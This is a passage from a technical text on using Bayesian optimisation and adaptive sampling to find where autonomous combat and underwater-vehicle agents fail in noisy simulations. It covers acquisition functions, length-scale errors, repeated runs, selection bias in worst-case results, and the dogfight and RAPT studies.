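Here "best" means the lowest score so far, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Φ(Z) is the probability that the new run will set a new low. Some searches use Φ(Z) alone as an acquisition function, called probability of improvement, but it doesn't account for how much lower the score might be, as expected improvement does. Expected improvement is zero at scenarios the simulator has already run.

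*Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) made the expected improvement rule popular. Many texts write its formula for maximisation, with μ − best in place of best − μ. Israelsen and colleagues print that version although their study minimises its score. A tester who copied it into a search for the lowest score would send the search towards the agent's easiest wins.

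Thompson sampling handles the trade-off by chance instead of with a formula. The computer draws one random curve from the Gaussian process, finds where that curve is lowest, and runs the simulator there. Every curve passes through the known scores but can vary widely where there are no runs, so the lowest point differs from draw to draw. According to Israelsen and colleagues, drawing curves in enough detail usually takes a lot of computation with three or more parameters. A tester with several machines can draw several curves and run the simulator at all their lowest points at the same time.

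The computer can also use the lower confidence bound to choose several scenarios to run at once. Because the uncertainty depends only on which scenarios have been run, the computer can pick one, reduce the uncertainty around it as if the run had finished, and pick the next before the first score is known.

Expected improvement accounts only for the next run. Frazier points out that it gives the best choice when a single run remains, but not necessarily when many remain. A planner could in principle work out the best sequence for the whole budget, but the calculation is so hard that the errors and extra computation often outweigh the gain.

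### Tracing the boundary between success and failure

A tester who wants the edge of the failure region needs runs where the score is close to the pass mark c. Once a search for the lowest score has found a severe defeat, it has little reason to visit such scenarios. A rule that Brent Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, known as the straddle, targets them directly:

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − c|

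The optimiser next simulates the scenario where this value is highest. The value is positive exactly when the surrogate's 95 per cent interval for the score contains the pass mark, which means the surrogate can't yet classify the scenario as a pass or a fail. Once the value is negative for every scenario, the surrogate has classified them all at that confidence level, and the tester has a natural reason to stop.

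Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe level set estimation, a close relative of Bayesian optimisation. In every round, it computes an interval for each setting and keeps only the range shared by all of that setting's intervals so far. It classifies a setting as a pass or a fail once the whole range is on one side of the pass mark. This can save runs, but the range can never widen. If the surrogate is overconfident in an early round, the error stays in the classification even after the surrogate's fit improves.

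The multiplier 1.96 is a convention. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with the square root of a random number drawn each round from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then above 1.96 in only about 15 per cent of rounds, so most runs stay closer to the predicted boundary and only occasional ones test areas where the predictions are less certain.

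### Two runs and the choice of the third

Suppose a search varies one scenario parameter, the starting range, rescaled so that x = 0 is the shortest range allowed and x = 1 the longest. Two simulated engagements have produced standardised scores of +1 (good) at x = 0.2 and −1 (bad) at x = 0.8. The kernel is squared-exponential with a variance of 1 and a length scale of 0.2, and there is no noise.

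The two runs are three length scales apart, so the kernel value between them is exp(−0.6² / (2 × 0.2²)) = exp(−4.5) = 0.011. At this distance, knowing the score of one run provides almost no information about the score of the other.

For a candidate at x = 0.6, the kernel value with the run at 0.2 is exp(−2) = 0.135, and with the run at 0.8 it is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. When there are two runs with scores of +1 and −1, the general formulas reduce to:

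μ = (0.135 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.011) = −0.476

σ² = 1 − (0.135² + 0.607² − 2 × 0.011 × 0.135 × 0.607) / (1 − 0.011²) = 0.616

So σ is 0.785, and the lower confidence bound with κ = 2 is −0.476 − 1.569 = −2.05. The same steps for two other candidates, along with expected improvement and the straddle for a pass mark of 0, give these values:

| x | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | Expected improvement | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
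| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.890 | −1.78 | 0.06 | 1.74 |
| 0.6 | −0.476 | 0.785 | −2.05 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | −0.613 | 0.795 | −2.20 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

The middle of the range is the most uncertain of the three candidates, but the surrogate predicts only an average score there. At the edge, x = 1.0, the predicted score is lower because the bad result at 0.8 is nearby, and the uncertainty is still large because there is no run on the far side. The lower confidence bound therefore selects the edge for the next run, and expected improvement also ranks it first. The straddle selects x = 0.5 instead, where the predicted score equals the pass mark. Two testers with the same data and surrogate but different targets would therefore run different engagements.

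Searches often visit the edges early, for the same reason as here, so limits that allow absurd fights soon cost runs.

Suppose the run at x = 1.0 returns a standardised score of 0, which is better than the surrogate predicted. With the kernel and scaling unchanged, the refitted surrogate's lowest bound is now near x = 0.6, at about −2.16. The refit rules out the longest ranges as the worst case, so the next run falls between the good result and the bad one.

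If the length scale is 0.05 instead, then after the first two runs the candidates at 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 are all at least four length scales from either run. The surrogate predicts almost exactly 0 at each, with an uncertainty of almost exactly 1, so their bounds are all −2.00 to two decimal places. The lowest bounds in the range, about −2.24, are at two points about 0.06 either side of the bad result at x = 0.8, so the third run would go at one of these points. Covering the range at that spacing could take a dozen or more runs.

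By the likelihood formula, the two scores are only about 1 per cent more probable under a length scale of 0.05 than under 0.2. The choice of the third engagement therefore depends on a length scale that the data barely constrain.

### Overconfident length scales

A length scale that is too long is worse than one that is too short, because it can make the search miss a failure. Suppose that simulated engagements at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 both scored +1. With a length scale of 0.2, the surrogate's uncertainty at x = 0.5 is 0.17 and the lower confidence bound is +0.75, so a search for low scores will hardly ever run that scenario. With a length scale of 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.98 and the bound is −1.69, so the scenario remains a strong candidate. A fourfold error in the length scale can therefore determine whether the search finds a narrow weakness at x = 0.5.

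*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) includes an experiment with surrogates that assume the wrong length scale. CVaR, conditional value at risk, is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The test function's true length scale for the environmental conditions was 0.2, and searches using surrogates that assumed 2.0 or 8.0 missed the worst outcomes. The proposed remedy runs a pool of candidate surrogates and discards those that fit badly. It discarded both of the wrong surrogates in every repetition, but the pool also contained the exact model that had generated the function, which no tester of a combat agent will have.

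Length scales that are too short are easier to notice than ones that are too long. *ALABI* (2026) compared a surrogate with sensible limits on its length scales to one whose limits forced them to be far too short. The second surrogate's sampled curves oscillated wildly, its uncertainty bands were much wider, and its predictions strayed from the true function. A search with such a surrogate wastes runs, but the tester can see from the wide bands that little is known. Some methods shorten the length scale on purpose as the search goes on. *Wasserstein Barycenter Gaussian Process based Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes this as accepting more runs at inferior points in return for more exploration. That is often worthwhile in a failure search, because an easy win for the agent uses up only one run, while a missed weakness may do much more harm.

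Errors in the assumed smoothness alone may be less serious. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested surrogates that assumed the functions were smoother than they were. Its stopping rule still reached the required accuracy in all 200 trials and saved 22 to 56 per cent of the evaluations. However, some trials supplied the true length scale, and the functions were drawn at random from a kernel of the same family as the surrogates' and had none of the jumps that a change of tactics can cause.

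### Too few first runs

The likelihood tends to be unreliable at the start of a search, when the choice of the next runs depends on it most. If the first engagements all end in wins with similar scores, the likelihood is highest for long length scales, because a nearly flat surrogate fits similar scores best. The surrogate then predicts similar wins everywhere with little uncertainty. Such a first sample is quite likely if the agent wins most of its fights and fails only in a few parts of the search space.

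Israelsen and colleagues describe a related problem. The likelihood can have several peaks, and with sparse data the highest often belongs to a surrogate that overfits the few known scores. They restricted the kernel's settings to a plausible range and added the remaining uncertainty about those settings to the uncertainty of each prediction. They considered cross-validation, which tests the surrogate on runs left out of the fit, but its error estimates vary too much when there are few runs.

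The search can then make a bad fit worse. It concentrates runs near the lowest score found so far, and Li and Luo argue that this may make the surrogate overconfident in the region that determines the next choice. In their example, the search looks for the maximum of a curve with two equal peaks of about 0.93, starting from five random points and choosing runs by probability of improvement. After ten iterations, the ordinary search had found nothing better than 0.82. A version that treated the noise variance as ten times larger had reached the region of a peak, with a noisy best reading of 0.97. The developers of the method chose this one small example to show the problem. The remedy also requires a nonzero noise variance to multiply. If the simulator always returns the same score for the same inputs, the tester would first have to add an artificial noise term.

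A simpler protection is to start with more runs. Betti and colleagues tried several adaptive methods on a boundary that curved back and forth sharply. Early in the search, space-filling samples, which ignored previous results, mapped the boundary better than any of the adaptive methods. They suggest a larger first sample when the tester expects a complicated boundary. For an agent with many rules or several trained policies, the usual ten initial runs per parameter may well be too few.

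### Abrupt changes in the agent's behaviour

No length scale works well for a surrogate when the score jumps, such as a sudden drop where an agent changes from attacking to withdrawing. A short length scale lets the surrogate follow the drop, but each result in the smooth areas elsewhere then informs predictions only close to it. A long one turns the drop into a gentle slope, which puts the boundary of the failure region in the wrong place.

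Betti and colleagues measured the effect in simulations outside combat. In one, a disk rolls across a landscape with two hollows between two walls and comes to rest in one of the hollows. The launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls determine which one, and a tiny change in any of them can switch the outcome. Each search started with 20 runs and could use up to 250. The team then measured how well it had separated the two outcomes using the F1 score, which falls with missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classification.

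The straddle rule with a Matérn surrogate did well with few runs, but it never reached an F1 score of 0.97 from any of 200 starting samples. In a four-parameter model of a genetic switch, the Gaussian process searches never reached 0.95. Those surrogates had a favourable setup, which included refitting the length scales and smoothness after each batch.

The team's alternative labels each run as one of two outcomes, ignoring how high or low the score is. It then fits a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between the outcomes as far as possible from the nearest runs on both sides. It spreads new runs along this estimated boundary. On the genetic switch, this was the only method to reach 0.99 from more than a negligible share of starting samples.

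Discarding the score is a disadvantage when an agent rarely fails. If every first run is a pass, a classifier has no boundary to refine, but a surrogate for the score can still follow a downward trend. Betti and colleagues also concede that their method refines a boundary the first sample has already found, with no obvious reason to discover a separate one. An agent that fails at both very short and very long ranges has at least two such boundaries. A tester could start with a surrogate for the score and switch to a classifier once the runs include several failures, perhaps adding some random runs throughout to look for other failure regions.

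Those random runs can also reveal a bad kernel. Before each run, the surrogate predicts a score and gives an uncertainty, and the tester can record how often the actual score falls more than two standard deviations from the prediction. With a good fit, this should happen in about one run in 20. If it happens in one run in five, the surrogate is overconfident, and the tester should shorten the length scale, change the kernel or stop trusting the bounds. Li and Luo's method automates a similar comparison and gives the data less weight when the errors are larger than the surrogate predicted. Runs chosen by the acquisition function are not enough for this check, because they leave untested the areas where an overconfident surrogate predicts no failures.

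## Engagements that end differently each time they are run

The search described so far relies on a scenario returning the same score every time, but combat simulators seldom work that way. In the simulated dogfights of Israelsen and colleagues, the result depends partly on wind, weather, terrain, sensor error, the pilots' reaction delays and where the fighters start. The simulator draws such values from a random number generator, so a new seed (the generator's starting value) produces a new fight. If a fighter's radar detects its opponent a second earlier in one run than in another, the fighter may shoot first and force the opponent to evade, and the two runs then have little in common.

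*The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* (2000) argues that shortcuts for removing chance, such as replacing every random quantity with its average, almost always bias the outcome, and gives examples from detection, tracking and attrition. Suppose an agent wins if it detects its opponent beyond 35 kilometres and loses otherwise. If it detects the opponent at 30 kilometres in half the runs and at 50 in the rest, it loses half its fights, but a simulator that always used the average of 40 would show it winning every time. Using one seed for every run is no better, because the search then finds scenarios that go badly with that seed.

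Modellers also choose where to put randomness in a simulator and how much to add. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, shows that these choices can change the results substantially. A tester who reports that an agent loses a scenario 20 per cent of the time should therefore also report the simulator's noise settings.

### Which scenario is the worst

An average score can obscure how often an agent loses. On the time-to-kill score, a fighter that wins at 100 seconds in half its runs (scoring 100) and dies at 100 seconds in the rest (scoring 500) averages 300, the same as one that always draws. Armstrong found a similar problem with missile exchanges between ships in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*. Models with and without chance gave similar average numbers of surviving ships, but the average alone could be highly misleading about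 how the battle was likely to end.

The tester therefore has to choose what "worst" means. Here are three invented scenarios, scored from 0 to 1 with lower worse and a pass mark of 0.5:

| Scenario | Scores | Mean | 10% quantile | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% |
| B | 0.20 in 60% of runs, 0.75 in the rest | 0.42 | 0.20 | 60% |
| C | 0 in 20% of runs, 0.90 in the rest | 0.72 | 0 | 20% |

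The 10 per cent quantile is the score below which the worst tenth of runs fall. B has the lowest mean, C the lowest quantile and A the highest chance of failure. The chance of failure is the natural measure of how reliably the agent meets its standard. A low quantile such as this one suits a tester who worries about an agent that usually wins easily but occasionally does something disastrous.

Estimating a low quantile takes many runs. Ten runs have only a 40 per cent chance of including an outcome that occurs once in 20, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Estimating the mean takes fewer runs, and standard Bayesian optimisation works with the mean directly. It is therefore reasonable to start with the mean, but these advantages do not justify using it alone.

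Some recent methods combine the mean with the variance. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (2021) looks for settings that perform well and vary little. Dai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design*, offer a version of the same idea in which the user picks a weight ω between 0 and 1:

value(x) = ω × mean(x) − (1 − ω) × variance(x)

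This makes sense for choosing a dependable setting, but a tester who looked for the lowest value instead could rank scenarios wrongly. If each run scores 1 for survival and 0 for death, and ω is 0.25, a scenario that kills the agent every time has a mean, variance and value of 0. One that kills it in two runs out of three has a mean of 0.33, a variance of 0.22 and a value of −0.08. The search would rank the second scenario as worse because its variance lowers its value, even though the agent sometimes survives it.

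### The dogfight studies

Israelsen and Ahmed, who worked at the University of Colorado, dealt with this kind of chance in air combat in three papers from 2016 and 2017. They aimed to build computer-controlled opponents for training pilots. Their co-authors on the two longer papers included staff of Orbit Logic, the company that supplied the simulator and the agent.

The Mission Simulation System models the aircraft, avionics, sensors, weapons and countermeasures in detail. A blue fighter enters a zone that a red fighter defends. Both follow waypoint routes that bring them together repeatedly during a run of up to 300 seconds. The red fighter's settings never change.

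The blue fighter is a state machine with ten adjustable settings, according to the 2017 paper (the earlier two papers give eleven). Four of them set its speed and altitude on patrol, its speed when closing on an enemy, and its minimum altitude in combat. Another sets the distance at which it starts to pursue, and two limit how far the enemy may be off its nose, sideways and vertically, during a pursuit. The last three are delays in reacting to a sensor track, selecting a weapon, and firing once it has a lock.

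In *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots* (2016), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues searched only the firing delay and the closing speed, having found that no other setting mattered much in this scenario. To see how noisy the score was, they varied one of the two at a time and ran the fight 20 times at each of 1,000 values. The results varied widely, and they also describe the score as discontinuous.

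### Repeat, multi-point and hybrid sampling

An ordinary search runs one fight before refitting the surrogate each time. The studies compared this with three alternatives. Repeat sampling runs the same setting several times before refitting. Multi-point sampling picks several settings and runs each once. The hybrid picks several settings and runs each several times.

The team tried twelve schemes, combining 1, 3, 5 or 10 repeats with 1, 3 or 5 settings per round. They tried each scheme with expected improvement, the confidence bound and Thompson sampling as acquisition functions. After 20 initial runs, a budget of 500 leaves 480 for the search. The ordinary search can test 480 settings with these, while a hybrid with three settings per round and three repeats of each tests about 160.

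Repeats help because they show the noise directly. Suppose two nearby settings score 100 and 500. Either the score changes steeply between them, which the surrogate can fit with a short length scale, or the difference is luck, which it can fit with a large noise variance. If two runs of the same setting score 100 and 500, the difference can only be noise. With a good estimate of the noise, the surrogate can attribute the remaining differences to the settings.

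Averaging repeats also makes each measurement more precise. If one run has noise variance r², the average of *a* runs has variance r²/*a*. In the fight that is equally likely to end in a win or a death at 100 seconds, a single score has a standard deviation of 200 seconds. Averaging four runs reduces this to 100 seconds and averaging sixteen reduces it to 50, so each halving takes four times as many runs.

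Israelsen and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data, where they knew the true noise variance. They started with 15 random points, added new points by repeat or multi-point sampling, and did this 100 times. Multi-point sampling clearly overestimated the noise. With repeats, the likelihood had a sharp peak at the true value but a higher one at a value that was much too large. Repeats would therefore have helped only if the fitting program had stopped at the lower peak, or if the tester had ruled out the larger value in advance. They made little difference to the estimates of the length scale. The evidence for this explanation of why repeats help is therefore weaker than the argument for it.

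The team also insisted on giving the surrogate every run separately, because an average hides how much the runs varied. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (Binois and Larson, 2025) shows that the surrogate can use the average without losing that information if it also has the number of repeats and the noise variance, which the tester can estimate from the spread of the runs. With 50 settings and ten runs of each, the surrogate then inverts a 50 × 50 matrix instead of a 500 × 500 one, which takes about a thousandth of the work.

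This would probably have avoided a problem in the 2016 experiments, where searches with many repeats tended to stop early because the computer could no longer invert the matrix reliably. Repeated runs of one setting produce rows that differ only by the noise term on the diagonal, so the rows are nearly identical if the estimated noise is small.

### What the searches found

In the 2017 paper, the team first tested the schemes on a standard three-dimensional test function with added noise that had a standard deviation of 5. They ran each scheme ten times, with up to 200 measurements. Repeat and hybrid sampling generally came closer to the true minimum than the other schemes, with less variation between searches. They also predicted the mean more accurately. Their uncertainty estimates varied less between searches but were no more accurate.

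For the dogfight, each scheme again ran ten times. The firing delay could range from 0 to 5 and the closing speed from 0 to 500. The team compared the results with a grid search of 10,000 simulations. Schemes that used both several settings and several repeats produced estimates of the best setting that clustered more tightly and were closer to the grid search result. Neither repeats nor multiple settings were clearly better on their own.

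The surrogate from the hybrid with three of each also resembled the grid's surface more closely. It showed two large areas of good results, at low closing speeds and moderate firing delays, and poor results at high speeds. The team then replayed one fight of each kind:

| Firing delay | Closing speed | Time-to-kill score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 125 | 23.4 | Blue wins after 23.4 seconds |
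| 3.00 | 450 | 403.95 | Blue dies after about 196 seconds |

In both fights the blue fighter lost its radar lock after launching a missile. At the lower speed it regained the lock and guided the missile to the target. At the higher speed it couldn't turn in time, and the missile missed. This kind of diagnosis is useful, and a tester would want the same for a failure. However, the simulator is so noisy that measuring how often each setting ends that way takes repeated runs, not just two replays.

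The case for the hybrid is promising but not strong. Israelsen and Ahmed (2016), in *Hybrid Repeat/Multi-point Sampling for Highly Volatile Objective Functions*, ran each scheme four times and call their results preliminary and in need of statistical verification. The 2017 paper raised this to ten runs and concludes that the hybrid generally gave more accurate surrogates and tuned the agent more efficiently, but it presents the comparison mostly as plots. On how repeatably the searches found the best dogfight settings, it claims only that some hybrid schemes did better than the ordinary search. One or two of the six hybrids could look good by luck. Luck is less likely because the same pattern appeared on the test function, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

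### From tuning an agent to testing it

All of this work tuned an agent to win, and none of the three papers shows that the hybrid finds failures faster.

A failure search varies the scenario instead of the agent, so some of what counted as noise would become a scenario parameter. Wind, for example, varied at random in these fights, but a tester who suspects the agent handles crosswinds badly can set the wind speed and search over it. This reduces the noise and adds a dimension to the search. The 2017 paper suggests adding weather, wind, terrain and visibility to the search, though for training human pilots.

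The noise will also be in a different place. If the fighter dies with probability p, and every win or death comes at t seconds, the variance of the time-to-kill score is:

variance = p(1 − p) × (600 − 2t)²

The standard deviation of the score is largest when the fighter dies half the time. A tuning search makes more and more of its runs where the agent wins reliably and the scores vary little. A search for the boundary between success and failure concentrates its runs where the scores vary most, if the tester sets that boundary at a 50 per cent death rate. With t = 100, the standard deviation is 87 seconds at a death rate of 5 per cent and 200 seconds at 50 per cent, so the boundary search needs about five times as many repeats for the same precision. The number of repeats that worked for tuning may therefore be too low for testing.

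A developer can also stop after finding one good setting, whereas a tester wants to find every separate kind of failure. Repeating a setting uses a run that could have tested a new one, which is a real drawback in a failure search. Israelsen and colleagues leave open how to balance repeats against new settings.

### Choosing the number of repeats

Later work tries to choose the number of repeats during the search. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) found that repeats can make a surrogate more accurate as well as faster to compute, especially when the noise differs across settings. Methods that planned more steps ahead tended to choose more repeats.

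Dai and colleagues run noisier settings more times. They choose a target variance R² and run each setting σ²(x)/R² times, rounded up, where σ²(x) is the noise variance at setting x. Their analysis suggests a target that depends on how many runs fit in a batch. With 16 runs per batch, the noisiest setting gets three runs, and any setting with a third of that variance or less gets one. With 100 runs per batch, the noisiest gets nine. They also limit repeats in the first half of the search, when many runs go to settings that turn out not to matter.

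Binois and Larson instead ask for enough repeats to reduce the surrogate's variance at the new setting by a chosen share, such as a fifth. If the noise variance is 16 times the surrogate's variance there, a one-fifth reduction takes four runs. They designed their method for cases in which preparing a setting takes much more work than running it again. A combat simulator that takes minutes to load terrain and only seconds to run the fight would fit this description.

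Both methods need an estimate of how the noise varies between scenarios. A surrogate that assumes the same noise everywhere will give too much weight to a single result in a fight that could go either way, and may treat a real drop in score as noise where the outcome hardly varies. Dai and colleagues fit a second Gaussian process to the spread of the repeated runs and use a cautious upper estimate of the variance. This caution matters in combat because a few runs can fail to show the noise. If an agent loses a scenario one time in five, three runs have a 51 per cent chance of all being wins, which would make the scenario look free of noise.

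Binois and Larson estimate the mean and the noise together, but assume constant noise if the data don't support anything more complicated, which is a sensible precaution when there are few repeats. They tested their method on standard test problems, and Dai and colleagues used data on plant growth and on tuning machine-learning models, but neither team tested its method on combat.

### Surrogates for wins and losses

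These methods also assume that the noise is normally distributed. A fight that ends in either a quick win or a quick death produces two clusters of scores with few in between. For the fight at 100 seconds, a normal surrogate would put the most likely score at 300, although no run produces that score. Averages over many repeats are closer to normal, but a search can rarely run that many.

If the tester only wants the chance of losing, the surrogate can model it directly. A Gaussian process fitted to ones and zeros may predict a loss rate below 0 or above 1. The usual solution is to let the Gaussian process describe a hidden quantity g(x), which can take any value, and convert it into a probability:

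chance of loss at x = Φ(g(x))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, so g = 0 means a 50 per cent chance of loss, g = −1 means 16 per cent and g = 1 means 84 per cent. If the agent loses k of the a runs at some setting, the likelihood is proportional to Φ(g)ᵏ × (1 − Φ(g))ᵃ⁻ᵏ. The surrogate then automatically accounts for outcomes varying most when the chance of loss is near one half.

Without the normal assumption, the formulas for the Gaussian process's mean and variance no longer apply exactly, and Binois and Larson mention the extra computation needed to approximate them. A simpler option is to treat the observed share of losses as a score with noise variance p(1 − p)/a, using the observed share for p. This works reasonably well with many repeats but badly with few. If an agent wins all ten runs, its observed loss rate and estimated variance are both 0, so the surrogate treats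 the scenario as certainly safe. Yet an agent that loses a quarter of its fights has a 5.6 per cent chance of winning ten in a row.

A win-or-loss surrogate also ignores how long each engagement lasted. A tester could keep this information by fitting three surrogates, for the chance of death, the time to a death and the time to any other ending, and combining them into the measure of "worst" that the test requires. Each surrogate has less data to learn from, so this is more practical late in a search than early.

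### Bad luck in the worst result

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and the agent's true loss rate is 20 per cent in all of them. In any one scenario, the chance of five or more losses is 3.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 100 shows losses of 50 per cent or more is:

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

On average, the worst scenario will show a loss rate of about 55 per cent. A tester who reported that figure would be describing a weakness that doesn't exist. The ten runs are genuine and the loss rate is calculated correctly, but the tester picked the scenario because its runs had gone badly.

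A search can make the same mistake while it is running. If expected improvement measures progress against the lowest score seen so far, one unlucky run can set a level that no scenario can beat on average, and the search then undervalues scenarios that really are worse. Israelsen and colleagues note that when scores are noisy, progress should be measured against the best predicted mean instead. This helps because the surrogate also uses neighbouring results, so an isolated extreme score has less effect on its prediction.

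Binois and Larson also guard against accepting a new setting that looks better than the current best simply because its estimate is less certain. They don't accept it until the variance of its estimate is at most four times that of the current best, and they run more repeats if necessary. A failure search could apply the same rule before accepting a new worst scenario.

None of this removes the bias from the loss rate that the tester reports. To remove it, the tester should rerun the selected scenarios with new seeds and calculate the rate from the new runs alone. About 60 new runs of a scenario give a 95 per cent margin of roughly 10 percentage points when the loss rate is near 20 per cent. If the agent lost five of the original ten runs and loses 12 of the 60 new ones, the estimate is 20 per cent. Pooling all 70 would give 24 per cent, because the original runs include the bad luck that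 led to the scenario's selection.

Confirming the five worst scenarios this way takes 300 runs, or 20 hours on one machine at four minutes a run. The tester should set those runs aside before the search begins, since the search will otherwise use all the available runs. The tester should also report all five confirmed rates, because reporting only the worst would bring back a smaller version of the same bias. Fresh runs also can't recover a failure that the search missed. If the agent loses a scenario half the time, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will lose two or fewer of ten runs, and the tester would then probably never select that scenario.

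The original seeds are still worth keeping because they let developers replay the exact fights that the agent lost and find out why, even when such defeats are rare in the fresh runs.

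## Searches run on military simulations

The dogfight studies tuned a fighter to win. Work on underwater vehicles provides a much fuller record of searching for an agent's failures and then checking some of them outside the simulator. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) with funding from the US Department of Defense and delivered it to the Navy's test range at Keyport, Washington.

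A test range can put a vehicle in the water only a few dozen times in a campaign, and a trial with a predictable result wastes one of those chances. RAPT therefore searches a simulation for pairs of almost identical scenarios that end differently. Its developers call the place between them a performance boundary. This resembles the boundary target described earlier, but it needs no pass mark, so the search can also find an abrupt change between two kinds of success or two kinds of failure.

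The simulated vehicles survey an area, transmit data and return. No opponent tries to stop them, so the results are more informative about testing decision agents in general than about testing them in combat.

### Adaptive sampling

The early version of RAPT used a Gaussian process. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe a vehicle that must cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. The six scenario parameters are the east and north positions of three square obstacles in the area. The agent follows a fixed rule of turning back when it estimates that the remaining distance is more than its battery allows.

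RAPT sends the next run to the scenario where this quantity is largest:

priority(x) = |slope of μ(x)|ᵍ × σ(x)ᵛ

Here μ and σ are the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty, and the tester picks the exponents g and v. With both exponents set to 1, a scenario where the predicted score changes steeply (a slope of 2) and the uncertainty is 0.3 gets a priority of 0.6. A scenario where the predicted score barely changes (a slope of 0.1) gets 0.09, even if its uncertainty is 0.9.

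The team compared this search with Latin hypercube sampling on mathematical functions with known boundaries. On a function made of flat plates with sharp edges, the search covered nearly the whole boundary in fewer than half as many runs.

The Gaussian process did not survive the move to larger problems. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, wanted to search 18 parameters with hundreds of thousands of runs. For 850,000 runs, the table of kernel values alone would fill about 5.8 terabytes at eight bytes a value. He replaced the surrogate with a simpler estimate that uses only the runs nearest to a candidate scenario:

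priority(x) = (variation among the neighbours' results)ᵍ × (average distance to the neighbours)ᵛ

When results fall into categories such as pass and fail, the variation is the share of pairs of neighbours that have different results. For ten neighbours, it is 0.56 with five passes and five failures, and 0.20 with nine passes and one failure.

If all ten runs are passes, this factor is 0, which makes the whole product 0 however far away those runs are. A small pocket of failures inside a large area of successes would therefore get the lowest possible priority until a run landed in it by chance. In a later campaign, Mullins set aside 30,000 of 150,000 runs for a global search, which gives some protection against missing such a pocket.

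He tested both versions against a Sobol design, a fixed sequence of points that fills the parameter space evenly. These are the numbers of runs each needed to cover 90 per cent of the known boundaries:

| Test function | Sobol design | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, mixed peaks, slopes and cliffs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Two parameters, flat plates with sharp edges | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
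| Three parameters, flat plates with sharp edges | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The adaptive methods helped most where the edges were sharp. With a third parameter, though, the Gaussian process reduced the number of runs needed by less than a fifth. Mullins also gives accuracy figures for a fixed number of runs, but the figures for the two two-parameter functions are almost identical, even though the functions are quite different. This looks like a copying error.

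Parameters that do not affect the result make this search less effective, because they still add to the distance between scenarios. Mullins fits a classification tree to estimate how much each parameter matters, then scales down the unimportant ones. When he added up to ten irrelevant parameters to the three-parameter function, the share of runs close to a boundary fell by about 90 per cent without this scaling and by about 15 per cent with it.

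### A million runs of one mission

In the 18-parameter study, the vehicle had to survey three areas in order of priority, surface in a set zone during a time window to transmit data, and reach a recovery point, while avoiding obstacles and a no-go area. The parameters included the start time, the time window, the positions of the obstacles and zones, and the order of the surveys. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed its tasks and whether it followed the safety rules.

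The agent combined several hand-written behaviours, and its developers gave it poor judgement so that all four outcomes would occur often. This was sensible for a first demonstration, but it made the search easier than it would be with an agent that rarely fails.

Mullins submitted one million runs with a Sobol design and another million with the nearest-neighbour search. After he removed invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, about 850,000 Sobol runs and 883,000 nearest-neighbour runs remained.

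The adaptive search spread its runs more evenly across the outcomes. The share of samples on the most common boundary fell by 20 per cent, while the share on each of the others grew by at least half. Its samples were also about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average. Nobody knew where the true boundaries were, so it was impossible to measure how many either method had missed.

A 10 per cent gain is modest for a search of this size. By the study's conversion, a distance of 0.01 in the rescaled parameter space corresponds to a change of about 27 minutes in start time or 150 metres in a barrier's position. Neighbouring scenarios can therefore differ a good deal, so an engineer may struggle to tell which difference changed the outcome. The more even spread seems more useful than the gain, because testers have the fewest examples of rare outcomes.

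### Identifying the boundaries

The search leaves the tester with hundreds of thousands of results. RAPT reduces them to pairs in four steps:

1. Label each run with its outcome. If the scores are continuous, a clustering algorithm groups similar scores and supplies the labels.
2. Group runs that have the same outcome and are close together in the parameter space, so that two separate failure regions remain separate.
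3. For each run, find the nearest run in a group with a different outcome.
4. Keep the pairs that are closest together.

In one pair of runs, the important difference was the length of the time window for transmitting data. With the longer window, the vehicle used too much fuel trying to get past a barrier and did not complete its tasks, but it returned safely. With the shorter window, it gave up on the barrier sooner and saved enough fuel to finish every task. It then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, ran low on fuel and crossed the no-go area to get home. An engineer who saw only the second run might blame the route planning. The pair also shows that the time window for sending data can affect whether the vehicle obeys a safety rule.

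The work described so far assumed that a scenario always ends the same way. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added random currents and navigation drift. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in the first, stayed safe but missed part of its mission in the second, and finished the mission but broke a safety rule in the third.

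To characterise the noise, the researchers ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. They then built artificial test functions with the same kind of noise, which turned each sharp boundary into a blurred zone. As they widened this zone, the adaptive search lost its advantage. They tested standard deviations of up to 0.4. At 0.35, the search was spreading its points across the space as the Sobol design does, because outcomes overlapped too much for earlier results to guide it.

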